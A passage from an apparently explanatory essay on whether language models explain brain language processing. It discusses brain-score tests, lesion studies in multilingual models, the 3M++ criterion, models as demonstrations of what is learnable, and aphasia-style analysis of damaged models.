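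To check that the tests could be passed, Jia also used one brain recording in place of the language model. In one data set, repeated recordings matched in 744 of 864 comparisons on one test. In another data set, comparisons between different people failed overall. The tests can therefore detect real resemblances, but they may miss some. Jia's results are a good reason to distrust raw brain scores, but a weaker reason to think that models and brains have nothing in common.

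### Lesions that lower the brain score

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined lesions with brain scores, using the same recordings of *The Little Prince* and six models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They identified weights that were important for all three languages and others that mattered mainly for one. Then they zeroed the top 1% of each group and measured how well the damaged model predicted brain activity.

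Damaging the shared weights lowered the brain score by 60.32% on average. Damaging the weights for one language had a smaller effect, which was strongest in native speakers of that language. Damaging the French or English weights also affected scores for speakers of the other language more than scores for Chinese speakers, as one might expect from the similarity of French and English.

Cui and colleagues describe their conclusion as limited. The lesions show which weights a model needs to predict brain activity, but not that the cortex runs the same algorithm as a transformer. Lesions are better evidence than an intact model's score because they identify what the prediction depends on. However, since the lesions were made in the model, they provide causal evidence about the model and not the cortex.

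The shared lesion also severely damaged the models' ability to process language. In one model, perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that can no longer process language will probably predict brain activity badly whichever weights it has lost. Cui and colleagues compared the results with random ablation, but accept that this doesn't fully rule out the problem. They suggest comparing lesions that harm the model's use of language equally, to see whether some still lower the brain score more than others.

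Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, sensibly treat a model's success at predicting brain activity as evidence that it captures something relevant to how people process language. They think a claim about mechanism needs further evidence from behaviour, timing, interventions and biology. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, give an example in which the true mechanism was known. Researchers trained a model on simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. The model predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics problems, so it had apparently not learned Newton's laws.

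### A looser way to match a model to a brain

Brain scores may still have a place in a mechanistic explanation of the brain. Kaplan and Craver required a model's variables to correspond to parts of the mechanism, but no unit in a deep network corresponds to a particular neuron in every monkey, and no neuron in another monkey does either. In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins used this fact to propose a looser requirement called 3M++.

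The model must meet two conditions. First, it must run, which means taking the same kind of input as the animal, performing the task and predicting the animal's behaviour, including its mistakes. Second, researchers must relate the model to a brain the same way they relate one brain to another. For example, if the response of a neuron in one monkey is roughly 0.6 times that of one neuron in a second monkey plus 0.4 times that of another, researchers can also compare the first monkey's neuron with a similar weighted sum of the model's units. The model only has to match one monkey as well as another monkey does.

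According to Suzuki and Sugawara, Cao and Yamins think that some object-recognition networks meet both conditions. These networks make errors like those of people and monkeys, and their early, middle and late layers best predict the early, middle and late stages of the visual pathway. The second condition still excludes many networks, such as one with a single enormous hidden layer, which might recognise the same objects but would have nothing to match to the intermediate stages.

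Suzuki and Sugawara think it is too early to say that language models meet this standard. The models do well on many tests of grammar, but their predictions underestimate how much people slow down at misleading sentences such as "The old man the boats", in which "man" is a verb. They also learn from far more words than children hear. The second condition is hard to test. Neuroscientists understand the stages of vision fairly well, but they don't agree on a sequence of stages for language that a model's layers should match, or even on the boundaries of Broca's area.

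None of this affects an account of how Llama itself adds numbers.

### Language models as models of what is possible

Perhaps a language model can show only how language *could* work. Suzuki and Sugawara compare this use of models to one from economics. In 1971 Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved them as if each preferred about a third or more of its neighbours to be of its own kind. The counters ended up segregated. This undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it didn't show why any real city is segregated.

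Many claims in linguistics are also about what is possible or necessary. Some linguists argue that children couldn't learn grammar from what they hear without innate knowledge of language. If a network with no such knowledge learned the same grammar from similar input, that would count against their claim, even if the network worked nothing like a child's brain.

The evidence so far is mixed. In 2025 Ziv and colleagues reported that many models do badly on some complex constructions and often learn patterns found in no human language more easily than natural ones. Johnsen found the same year that models trained to follow instructions could generally judge sentences by their hierarchical structure. Other researchers trained models on at most 100 million words, about as much as a child hears, and got good results on grammar tests. But many of the best of these models were trained on the same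 text hundreds or thousands of times, which makes the comparison with a child less convincing.

Suzuki and Sugawara reject two extreme views of language models. Some linguists dismiss the models because they don't reveal how people process language, which overlooks what they can show about what is possible. Others want to replace theories of grammar with language models, which treats a possible way of learning as the actual one. Suzuki and Sugawara place models on a scale between the two, and a model moves along it as evidence accumulates that it works the way people do.

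### Whether an artefact needs evidence from brains

A researcher who only wants to explain a language model can go further and argue that brain data are irrelevant. Suppose neuroscientists discover that people represent the months as positions on a circle. She might then look for a circle in Llama, but she would have to test the idea by swapping activations. Successful swaps would be equally convincing wherever she got the idea, and no recording from a person could save the idea if the swaps failed.

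This argument is right about what confirms an explanation, but researchers also need ideas to test and ways of testing them. Neuroscientists have long debated whether a concept depends on single cells or on patterns across many, and people who study language models now face the same question. Serre and Pavlick point out that research on language models can also give neuroscientists ideas. Adding a particular pattern to a language model's activations can make it produce the opposite of a word, so neuroscientists could look for similar patterns in the brain. They think this exchange is useful even if brains and language models use different mechanisms.

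Researchers have also borrowed methods from the study of brain damage to study language models. Roll and colleagues found at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage, so a simple count of failures would have shown little difference. Using clinical categories, they found that feed-forward damage tends to make the output vague or off topic, while attention damage has more effect on fluency and the forms of words. They also found that damage in roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect, although brain scores are often highest in the middle and late layers.

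The patients' tests are more useful than their brain scans as an outside check on claims about a model. If a model's middle layers carry the meanings of words, disrupting those layers should produce errors of meaning. Fridriksson and colleagues found that such errors peaked when they disrupted roughly layers 8 to 20 of 40. Clinicians defined this type of error long before anyone had a theory about the model's layers, so nobody could have chosen the definition to suit the theory. But a mismatch with patients' lesions would not refute the claim about the middle layers, because a model may process meaning differently from a brain.

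Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers treat mechanisms found in models as hypotheses about the outside world and test them there independently. Likewise, when someone proposes that a language model uses a mechanism found in the brain, researchers should treat the proposal as a hypothesis and test it independently in the model.
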